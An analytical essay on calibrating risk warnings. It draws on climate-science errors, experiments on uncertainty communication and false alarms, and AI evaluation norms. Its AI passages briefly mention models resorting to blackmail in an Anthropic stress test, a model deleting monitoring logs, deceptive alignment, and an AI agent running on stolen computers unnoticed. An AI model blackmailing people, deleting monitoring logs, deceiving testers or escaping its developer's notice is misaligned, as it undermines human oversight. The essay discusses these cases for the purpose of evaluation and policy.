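The RCP8.5 error came from careless wording, poor communication between two groups of modellers and the convenience of an extreme case. Belief in high stakes did not cause it but may have slowed the correction. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, Mann (2020) objected to Hausfather and Peters' article and began by noting that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Whether opponents will exploit a correction has no bearing on whether it is right. Much of the delay, though, arose because each new set of scenarios takes years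 to build and run. The most persistent critics of the ‘business as usual’ label also included climate scientists who were worried about warming.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC made a cruder mistake in 2007. In its volume on the impacts of climate change, it wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciologists later calculated that, to disappear by then, the ice would have had to melt about 25 times faster than in recent decades.

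The date came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 *New Scientist* article reporting the remarks of one Indian glaciologist. Another figure in the same paragraph seems to come from a 1996 report by a Russian scientist, who gave the year as 2350. Reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the authors did not properly address their comments. The claim did not appear in the IPCC's summary for policymakers or in its volume on physical science.

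In November 2009 the Indian government published a paper disputing that the glaciers were retreating unusually fast, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010 the IPCC conceded that the 2035 claim was poorly substantiated and that it had not applied its own standards of evidence. The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and in August 2010 recommended a stronger role for editors, clearer rules for sources outside scientific journals and more care in stating uncertainty. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors.

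Days after the IPCC's admission, the *Mail on Sunday* quoted Murari Lal, a lead author of the chapter, as saying the team had highlighted the claim to push politicians to act. Lal denied saying this. If he did say it, the stakes contributed directly to the error. Without that quotation, careless copying is enough to explain the error, though a less alarming date might have drawn more suspicion. Pachauri's response delayed the correction, but heads of organisations often defend their work this way even when little is at stake.

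### One country's data

In April 2024 *Nature* published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They estimated that past emissions had already committed the world to losing 19 percent of its income by mid-century, compared with a world without further climate change. The press release, quoted in The Honest Broker's *Too Big to Fail* (2025), put this loss at six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) gives the figure as $38 trillion a year by 2049 and says that readers accessed the paper more than 300,000 times. A network of central banks used the study to update its estimates of climate damage, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

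*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. In one, Solomon Hsiang and two colleagues showed that the result depended heavily on faulty economic data from Uzbekistan. Removing that country lowered the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62 percent to 23 percent. In the other, Christof Schötz, a colleague of the Potsdam researchers, argued that the study treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they were. Two provinces that share a drought and a recession provide less evidence than two unrelated provinces, so the study had understated its uncertainty.

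Kotz and his colleagues released a revised analysis that month. The mid-century loss fell slightly, to 17 percent, but the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They planned to submit a new version for review, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. Schötz was harsher, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not* (2025) quotes him as saying that the paper provided no additional evidence of economic damage and could not support reliable projections.

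Nothing suggests that the authors tolerated bad data because they thought the stakes were high. Uneven checking is possible, but the critics belonged to the same field, and Hsiang had published high estimates of climate damage. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, accuses *Nature* of waiting more than 18 months to retract the paper after first learning of fatal flaws. Journals are often slow to retract papers on low-stakes subjects too, so the delay alone doesn't show that anyone was protecting the climate cause.

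### Patrick Brown's account

A week after *Nature* published his study of California wildfires in 2023, the climate scientist Patrick Brown wrote an article for *The Free Press* titled *I Left Out the Full Truth to Get My Climate Change Paper Published*. He and his colleagues had found that warming made extreme daily fire growth about 25 percent more frequent on average. Brown said he had deliberately not studied other causes, such as poor forest management and people starting fires, because he believed leading journals preferred a simple story about climate change. He didn't disown the result, but thought shaping it for the journal had made it less useful.

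*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, denied that the journal had a preferred story and said Brown's actions reflected poor research practices. She pointed out that reviewers had asked about other causes and that the authors had argued against including them. Steven Davis, a co-author, said Brown had little evidence that editors and reviewers were biased.

Brown said he was thinking of his career. The stakes of climate change could have mattered only indirectly, if editors favoured alarming results because they wanted action, and he did not show that they did. Confessing also did him less harm than it would have done most researchers, because he had left his university post for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticises climate alarm. His paper still shows how a study can mislead without containing a false sentence. A reader who learns only that warming increased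 extreme fire growth by 25 percent may assume that warming matters more than anything else, although the study never compared it with other factors.

### What carries over to AI

Many AI safety tests, like RCP8.5, are reasonable experiments but poor forecasts. In the Anthropic study where models resorted to blackmail, the researchers had closed off the models' other options, much as climate modellers use extreme emissions to get a clear signal. Anyone who presents such a result as how AI normally behaves repeats the mistake of calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". Researchers could make this mistake less likely by stating a test's purpose in its title, for example by calling the blackmail study a stress test.

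The comparison is much weaker as evidence about whether AI warnings are exaggerated. Climate scientists can test physical models against long records of temperature and sea level. Schmidt can rule out a sudden release of Arctic methane large enough to change the global climate, partly because none happened in two earlier periods when the Arctic was warmer than today. AI forecasts can't be checked this way, because machines have never been more capable than people. So neither the good record of climate projections nor the Himalayan error is evidence for or against a forecast of an AI takeover.

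It will also be harder to tell whether an AI warning was mistaken or heeded in time. Researchers had published many no-policy climate scenarios, so Hausfather could estimate how much of the fall in expected warming came from real progress and how much from an inflated starting point. If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2050, some people will credit the safeguards and others will say there was never any danger, and nobody has comparable baselines for AI that could settle the disagreement.

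The climate cases also do not fully test the effect of extreme stakes, because few climate scientists expect warming to kill everyone, even at 5°C. A researcher who would never exaggerate to prevent a fall in income might be more tempted to if she thought she was preventing extinction.

Corrections that took years in climate science would often come too late in AI. The Kotz paper stood for nearly 20 months and RCP8.5 remained in use for about 15 years, but the physics of carbon dioxide did not change in the meantime. A mistaken claim about an AI model could affect a law and go uncorrected until hardly anyone used that model. AI is starting to get formal assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, but none has the IPCC's decades of projections to check or its experience correcting public mistakes. Outsiders may not be able to find the mistakes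 at all. Hsiang and his colleagues could remove Uzbekistan from the data and rerun the analysis, but readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic cannot run a similar check.

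## How audiences respond to uncertainty and false alarms

Stephen Schneider's remark about making "little mention of any doubts" rests on the assumption that doubts put an audience off. People who give warnings based on weak evidence often also assume that a false alarm does little harm because the public soon forgets it. If both assumptions were right, exaggeration would usually work and rarely backfire. Researchers have tested both, though mostly with unemployment figures, vaccines and tornadoes.

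### Numerical ranges and vague hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. For example, one group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was small enough to be due to chance.

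Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10 to 34 percent, and others read a vague sentence like the one in the earlier experiments.

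The table shows how much each caveat changed trust, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The vague sentence had an effect of −0.55, so about 71 percent of people who saw no caveat trusted the number more than the average reader of the vague sentence did. For an effect of −0.15, the share is about 56 percent.

| | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, four online experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 |
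| Trust in the number, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source, four online experiments | No clear effect | −0.21 |
| Trust in the source, 12 countries | No clear effect | −0.09 |

A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since people should rely less on an uncertain figure. Speakers have more to fear from people losing trust in them, but ranges did not cause that. In the fifth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues varied a live BBC News article about unemployment and questioned about 1,500 of its readers. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

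In a second study, Kerr and colleagues found that showing a range also did not reduce trust in a forecast or its source, even though nobody can look up the answer in advance. They gave 2,309 British adults either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591, and some participants also saw its range of 371 to 1,081. But they cite one earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally.

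Some caveats fail because readers don't notice them. Adding the word "estimated" did not make a figure seem less certain to readers. Doubling the width of a range didn't either, probably because readers had nothing to compare it with. A researcher who tells a senator that the risk of an AI catastrophe is "an estimated 10 percent" therefore conveys almost no uncertainty. If she says "between 1 and 40 percent", she may also need to explain that this is a very wide range.

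The newest evidence supports the general result. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies had found no effect. But most of the 28 used fictitious situations with no real communicator, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a scientist they had seen on television for years.

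### Doubts without a number

In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the social psychologist Lauren Howe explains that she started from the idea that confident speakers persuade best, and wondered whether this put honest scientists at a disadvantage. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes the experiment she and her colleagues ran with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some participants read that global warming would raise sea levels by about 4 feet in the next century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. Giving the full range increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Giving only the worst case did not increase trust.

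Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. This removed the benefit of the range, and the share with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. The experiment cannot show exactly why, because the extra statement made the future sound both less predictable and more frightening.

Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable limits and avoid overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. This may protect trust, but it can mislead. A reader who sees "1 to 7 feet" and nothing about storms may think that 7 feet is the worst the coast has to withstand. The IPCC's 2007 range gave a similar impression by leaving out faster ice flow. Warnings about AI depend heavily on unknowns of this kind, such as how a system much more capable than people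 would behave. An honest speaker has to mention them even if the audience would trust a range with clear limits more.

She also has to mention that experts disagree, and audiences react badly to that. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that numerical ranges had only positive or neutral effects in the studies it covered, while disagreement among scientists never had a positive effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which covered 43 articles, suggests the damage is small. Disagreement made people's attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.12 standard deviations, but did not affect credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, by 0.09.

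A speaker may be able to admit disagreement and still give useful advice. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a Canadian study about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. Participants read that the danger was disputed, and they trusted the government marginally more when it called the micro-organism a potential risk and recommended precautions. An AI evaluator who says that deliberate evasion is unlikely but serious enough to delay a release gives the same kind of advice.

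### Supporters and sceptics

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, asked 1,001 Americans whether extreme weather had become more common. Participants then read either that hurricanes had become more frequent since 1900 or that they had not, with or without a statement that the evidence was uncertain. People who already agreed with the claim trusted it less with the caveat, while people who doubted the claim trusted it more.

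Trust in the information rose with agreement between the evidence and the reader's prior belief. For each standard deviation of agreement, it rose by 0.50 standard deviations without the caveat and only about 0.10 with it. An experiment on vaccine safety with 601 people produced a similar but weaker pattern. Some people may not react this way, since van der Bles and colleagues found that people's views on immigration did not change how they responded to uncertainty about migration figures.

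If the pattern holds for AI, advocates who test their speeches on supporters will be misled about other audiences, because supporters will prefer the confident version while undecided senators and sceptical journalists might trust the hedged one more. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, found something similar when they compared persuasive messages with balanced ones. Sceptical and neutral readers trusted the balanced messages more, while supporters trusted both equally. The balanced messages also covered risks and benefits, so the admission of uncertainty may not fully explain the added trust.

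Admitting uncertainty can also reduce support for an advocate's conclusion without reducing her credibility. In the hurricane experiment, people who believed that extreme weather had increased disliked the caveat on evidence that agreed with them, but the caveat still made them less sure that hurricanes had increased.

### When the evidence changes

Admitting uncertainty may also protect a speaker who turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people a fictitious announcement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. New evidence then overturned the claim. The authority lost less trust if it had communicated uncertainty at the start. Gretton and Mastroianni describe another experiment in which a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said. Trust generally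 fell, but less among people who had first heard an uncertain message.

In both experiments the first statement was too reassuring, so the results apply most directly to an AI company that calls a model safe and later finds a serious flaw. An advocate whose warning proves too alarming might benefit in the same way, but neither experiment tested this. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether trust changes when people hear about uncertainty repeatedly, as anyone who follows the AI debate does.

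### False alarms about the weather

Tornado warnings provide unusually good evidence about false alarms because forecasters issue many of them and people soon find out whether a tornado came. One analysis of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 compared areas with different shares of false warnings. With other influences on casualties held constant, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher in areas where that share was one standard deviation higher.

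These effects are large, and they persisted when the researchers measured false alarms over different areas and periods. But false alarms were not randomly assigned to places. Forecasters may issue more of them where tornadoes are hard to predict, and that difficulty may also make warnings there less useful.

In later survey research, a county's actual false alarm rate predicted how residents responded to tornado warnings, but not how high they thought the rate was. People also disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm. Residents may be learning from neighbours or from vaguely remembered warnings without being able to report the rate, or something else about those counties may explain their behaviour.

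In a 2015 experiment, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide, over a series of simulated winter nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Participants received a large penalty if they left the roads untreated before a freeze. A computer program gave advice, and the experimenters varied how often it raised a false alarm by recommending salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but also when they were very rare. Modestly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice. Telling participants the probability of a freeze helped them make better decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

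The finding about probabilities matters most for AI warnings. An advocate who fears that false alarms will lose her audience might be able to keep it, without warning less often, by stating a probability each time. If she says "one chance in twenty," she leads people to expect that nothing will happen nineteen times out of twenty.

A loss of trust doesn't always change what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports experiments that tried to change people's trust in scientists and found no effect on their health intentions. However, the interventions were brief, while residents of a tornado-prone county have had years to grow tired of sirens.

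### Why AI warnings are different

Precautions against AI can prevent the disaster itself, which makes heeded warnings look like false alarms. Tornado warnings don't have this problem, because sheltering doesn't affect whether a tornado arrives. Suppose five of ten warnings about AI systems concern real dangers, and precautions prevent four of the five disasters. The public sees one disaster and nine apparent false alarms, so the share of false alarms looks like 90 percent when it is really 50.

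Something like this happened with the millennium bug. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been invented. The same ambiguity lets advocates excuse a failed prediction by claiming that their warning worked. To prevent this, they could say in advance what they expect to happen if nobody acts, and test that prediction where it is safe to do so. If a company adds a safeguard because its model might delete monitoring logs, its researchers can run the model without the safeguard in a sealed test environment to see whether it deletes them.

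People also get far more practice judging weather warnings. A resident of Oklahoma may hear dozens of tornado warnings and learn how far to trust them, but human extinction could happen only once, so people can't learn to judge warnings of it the same way. The public will instead judge them by the record of smaller warnings, such as the one about GPT-2. Many people contribute to that record without coordinating, so a careful AI researcher may lose credibility because of a stranger's prediction, whereas a weather service can become more cautious after a run of its own false alarms.

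Neither the tornado research nor the road experiment involved deception. People may forgive a forecaster who misjudged a storm more readily than a researcher who privately believed the risk was 10 percent and told senators it was 50 percent. If so, the tornado results understate the damage an exposed exaggeration would do.

### An evening at Harvard

Few studies have measured how people respond to warnings about AI specifically. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a March 2026 Harvard event on Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

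About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

That figure makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40 to 60 percent) to the middle of the next (60 to 80). The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

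| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their views the most, and their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares think this is consistent with people updating their beliefs after hearing arguments. It is also consistent with newcomers being the easiest to persuade, and an hour's discussion cannot justify much more confidence about a question that experts have disputed for years. The decline among experts comes from only two people.

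The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median answer before the talk was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave on a similar question in 2023. Some people may have raised their answers afterward because they felt the occasion called for it, even though the survey was anonymous. There was no control group, which could have answered the same questions before and after a talk by someone who thinks the risk is small, or a lecture on another subject. A follow-up survey a month later would have shown whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including the self-selected audience and the social pressure.

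Larger experiments have tested the common complaint that warning of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

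This is good evidence against the complaint as a claim about public opinion, but weaker evidence against it as a claim about politics. People can worry about two things at once, but a legislature that spends a month on a superintelligence bill has less time for one about biased hiring software.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Scientists who fear for their credibility may avoid recommending anything. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,235 Americans read a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In different versions, the scientist reported a finding, described its risks, urged action in general or endorsed a particular policy. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he called for limits on emissions from coal power plants.

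Advocacy itself therefore did little harm, but some recommendations did. Readers may have objected to nuclear power, or been surprised to hear a climate scientist support it. Asking for more safety testing might not hurt an AI researcher's credibility, but asking for a worldwide halt might hurt it a good deal with listeners who oppose one. The result may not hold for someone who campaigns for years, since participants saw a single post by a man they had never heard of.

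An audience's existing trust may also affect how it judges a scientist's style. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, people who already trusted climate scientists found a personal story with a neutral outlook more credible than a plain factual account. An advocate who speaks about her own fears may therefore seem credible to people who already trust researchers like her, but this finding isn't evidence that she would persuade anyone else.

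### What remains unmeasured in the calculation

In the earlier calculation, a lie was worthwhile only if *a*, its boost to a bill's chances, exceeded *d* × *b*, the chance of exposure times the damage to a later policy. The experiments bear mainly on the part of *a* that comes from hiding uncertainty, which seems to be small. Leaving out a numerical range gains a speaker little or no trust, and leaving out expert disagreement improves attitudes by about a tenth of a standard deviation. But none of these studies compared an honest estimate with an inflated one. The Harvard event suggests that a speaker can raise newcomers' estimates in an hour, though it doesn't show whether Soares would have raised them less if he had given a lower number.

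The tornado evidence makes it hard to believe that false alarms do no harm. But it covers how households respond to many honest mistakes, whereas *b* is the effect of one exposed exaggeration on a vote. No study here measured *d*, the chance that anyone discovers the exaggeration.

One experiment could estimate *a* and *b* together. Researchers could show several thousand voters a fictional scientist's testimony for an AI safety bill, with the risk given as either 10 or 50 percent. They could then tell half of those shown 50 percent that the scientist had privately believed 10 percent, and ask everyone about a second bill. Perhaps the higher figure would raise support for the first bill by 4 percentage points, and learning of the lie would lower support for the second by 8. If support translated directly into a bill's chance of passing, the lie would help only if the chance of exposure were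 below one half. Voters' answers would be an imperfect guide to how senators respond, because senators have staff to check a witness's figures and may call the same witness again.

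## Which norms keep warnings calibrated

A witness who exaggerates to senators is betting that nobody will find out. Her colleagues can't control how the senators would react if they found out, but they can make discovery more likely and make it harder for her to fool herself. Researchers, funders and AI companies have tried several ways of doing this. Few have been tested much, and people can game all of them.

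### Separating probability, severity and evidence

The warning "AI could help terrorists start a pandemic" leaves out how likely this is and how good the evidence is. A frightened listener may infer both from the size of the disaster. The remedy is to state the probability, the severity and the strength of the evidence separately.

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has the best-known system for the probability and the evidence. Its authors express probability with fixed terms.

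| IPCC term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale rates confidence from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is, how good and consistent it is, and how much experts agree. A person can give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads with very high confidence, and give a new AI model a 50 percent chance of hiding its abilities with very low confidence.

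Readers often misunderstand probability terms such as "very likely". The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues (2009) asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each conveyed. Their answers strayed from the official meanings even when they had the IPCC's table to consult. In 2014 Budescu and a larger team reported the same problem in 24 countries. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", reduced the error but did not remove it. An AI researcher who calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning 2 percent, may therefore alarm people more than she intends.

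Writers can misunderstand each other too. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, took this to mean about a 65 percent chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

The 2023 claim that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" shows what the format changes. The researchers gave no probability, so the numbers in this rewritten version are invented:

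"We think there is a 10 percent chance (perhaps anywhere from 2 to 30 percent) that by the end of 2028 chatbots will enable people without scientific training to make a virus that could start a pandemic and kill millions. Our evidence is weak. Students found worrying information with chatbots, but we did not check whether they could have found it with a search engine, and nobody attempted laboratory work."

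This would still be a good reason to test chatbots more carefully, and in 2029 people could check whether the event had happened. But a speaker can follow the format and still mislead. She might give a range so wide that no result could prove her wrong, or use her speech to describe millions of deaths and put the weak evidence in an appendix.

### Scored forecasts

People who sincerely overestimate a danger will do so whatever format their warnings take. Scoring their forecasts can correct them if they give a probability for a precisely defined event by a fixed date. In a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly a tenth, which suggests that people can learn calibration.

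Scoring also works for AI systems. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests that AI systems enter, including the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI.

A journalist who hears that an AI-assisted attack will probably shut down a major hospital by June could therefore get a cheap second opinion from a bot with a good forecasting record. Career and social pressures in AI safety don't affect the bot directly, though it was trained partly on what people in the field have written. Its record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence of how reliable it is on human extinction.

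The same problem affects expert panels. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its standing panel about both near and distant events, so it can score some of the answers as the dates pass. But when it checked the near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The two groups' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their estimates closer together, but even the best would probably have closed only a little of the gap.

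Scoring can still test forecasts of the steps that come before a catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to take control could forecast whether, by the end of 2027, an AI agent will run on stolen computers for a week without its developer noticing. If such forecasts repeatedly prove too high, listeners have some reason to discount that person's forecast that AI will take control.

A forecaster can improve her record by answering only easy questions, so forecasters need to be compared on the same questions. Prizes can also reward exaggeration. Suppose 20 people all think an event has a 60 percent chance, and only the best score wins. If everyone says 60, they share the prize. If one says 95 instead, she has a 60 percent chance of winning it alone.

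### Showing the reasoning

When nobody can score a forecast, listeners can at least examine how the forecaster arrived at it. To make reasoning easier to examine, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy advises writers in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) to begin with a summary, say which considerations matter most to their conclusion, and state how confident they are in each major claim and why. Readers should be able to tell whether a claim rests on a careful review of studies, an expert's word or a vague memory.

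The evaluator who found six deleted monitoring logs could write: "My 5 percent estimate depends mostly on how I read two of the six transcripts. I have not repeated the tests with more disk space." A sceptical colleague could then start with those two transcripts instead of reading all 200.

There seems to be no experiment on whether writing this way makes people's conclusions more accurate, but it does make errors easier to find. David Thorstad could identify the missing step in Toby Ord's estimate of pandemic risk because Ord had published both the number and the discussion around it. A writer can still construct an argument for a number that really came from instinct or from friends, when it would be more transparent to say where the number came from.

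In *The Precipice*, Ord advises people who want to reduce existential risk not to exaggerate it. He writes that people already tend to dismiss such claims as hyperbole, and that exaggeration makes it harder for them to notice the careful work. He also warns that when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act, people feel entitled to do whatever it takes, and that one person without integrity can discredit the whole cause.

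This is the suspicion about high stakes, stated by someone who shares the worry about extinction. As a norm, though, it relies entirely on the speaker's conscience, so it can only restrain people who know they are exaggerating. If Thorstad's criticism is right, Ord's estimate of one in 30 shows that a writer can sincerely oppose exaggeration and still publish a figure without an adequate argument for it.

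### Paying people to find mistakes

Replication can catch errors that a conscientious author misses. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. Nearly all the originals had found statistically significant effects, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. Replication is good at exposing lucky results and selective analysis, but worse at exposing a bad design, because repeating the design repeats the mistake. If a study of cheating at chess counts some poor moves as hacking, an exact replication will count them too.

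Someone looking for errors in the original work might notice this. The University of Bern's ERROR project, launched in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a published paper and up to 2,500 more if they find serious mistakes. Payment could also encourage people who would otherwise keep quiet. The critic described earlier, who risked losing a grant, faced an expected loss of $8,000. A one-in-three chance at a $25,000 bounty would roughly offset that loss.

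ERROR checks papers only with their authors' cooperation, so researchers with something to hide can decline. A bounty may attract many trivial corrections unless it pays only for mistakes that change a conclusion. A critic who fears losing a career, rather than one grant, would need far more than $25,000.

Funders can pay directly for criticism of their views. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 in prizes to six essays that might change its views on AI. One argued that financial markets showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI soon. Another put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals during training, below 1 percent by default. The judges did not endorse all the winners' conclusions. The contest shows that the largest funder in AI safety was willing to reward arguments against its own central worry, but it doesn't show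 whether these arguments affected later grants. A less sincere funder could reward mild critics and then cite the contest as proof of its openness. Letting outsiders choose the winners would make that harder.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Nobody outside an AI company can check a result that depends on private data. Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. As an evaluator, Apollo benefits from this conclusion, but the argument is sound because a company can run a dangerous model internally for months before the public sees it.

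In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that evaluators would work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in Apollo's posts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave.

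| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One report, with editorial control |
| What the company can have removed | Anything in categories set beforehand; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
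| Further limits | None announced | Staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results about internal-only models |

Both OpenAI evaluators, Apollo and Transluce, can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will list the access it asked for and which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

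The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because final testing misses those models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the board's committee would learn of it but the public would not.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. In September, Sam Altman had pledged to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to employees' access. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary.

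OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if evaluators find that a model is unsafe to release, a long enough delay could make their warning useless.

There is some evidence that outside review changes what companies claim. METR criticised part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly (METR, 2026). It released both versions of its review and explained the differences.

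Statements about redactions are also useful because they differ between reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies and says that they withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In its heavily redacted November report on Anthropic, METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have good reason to rely less on the November conclusions, even if they are correct.

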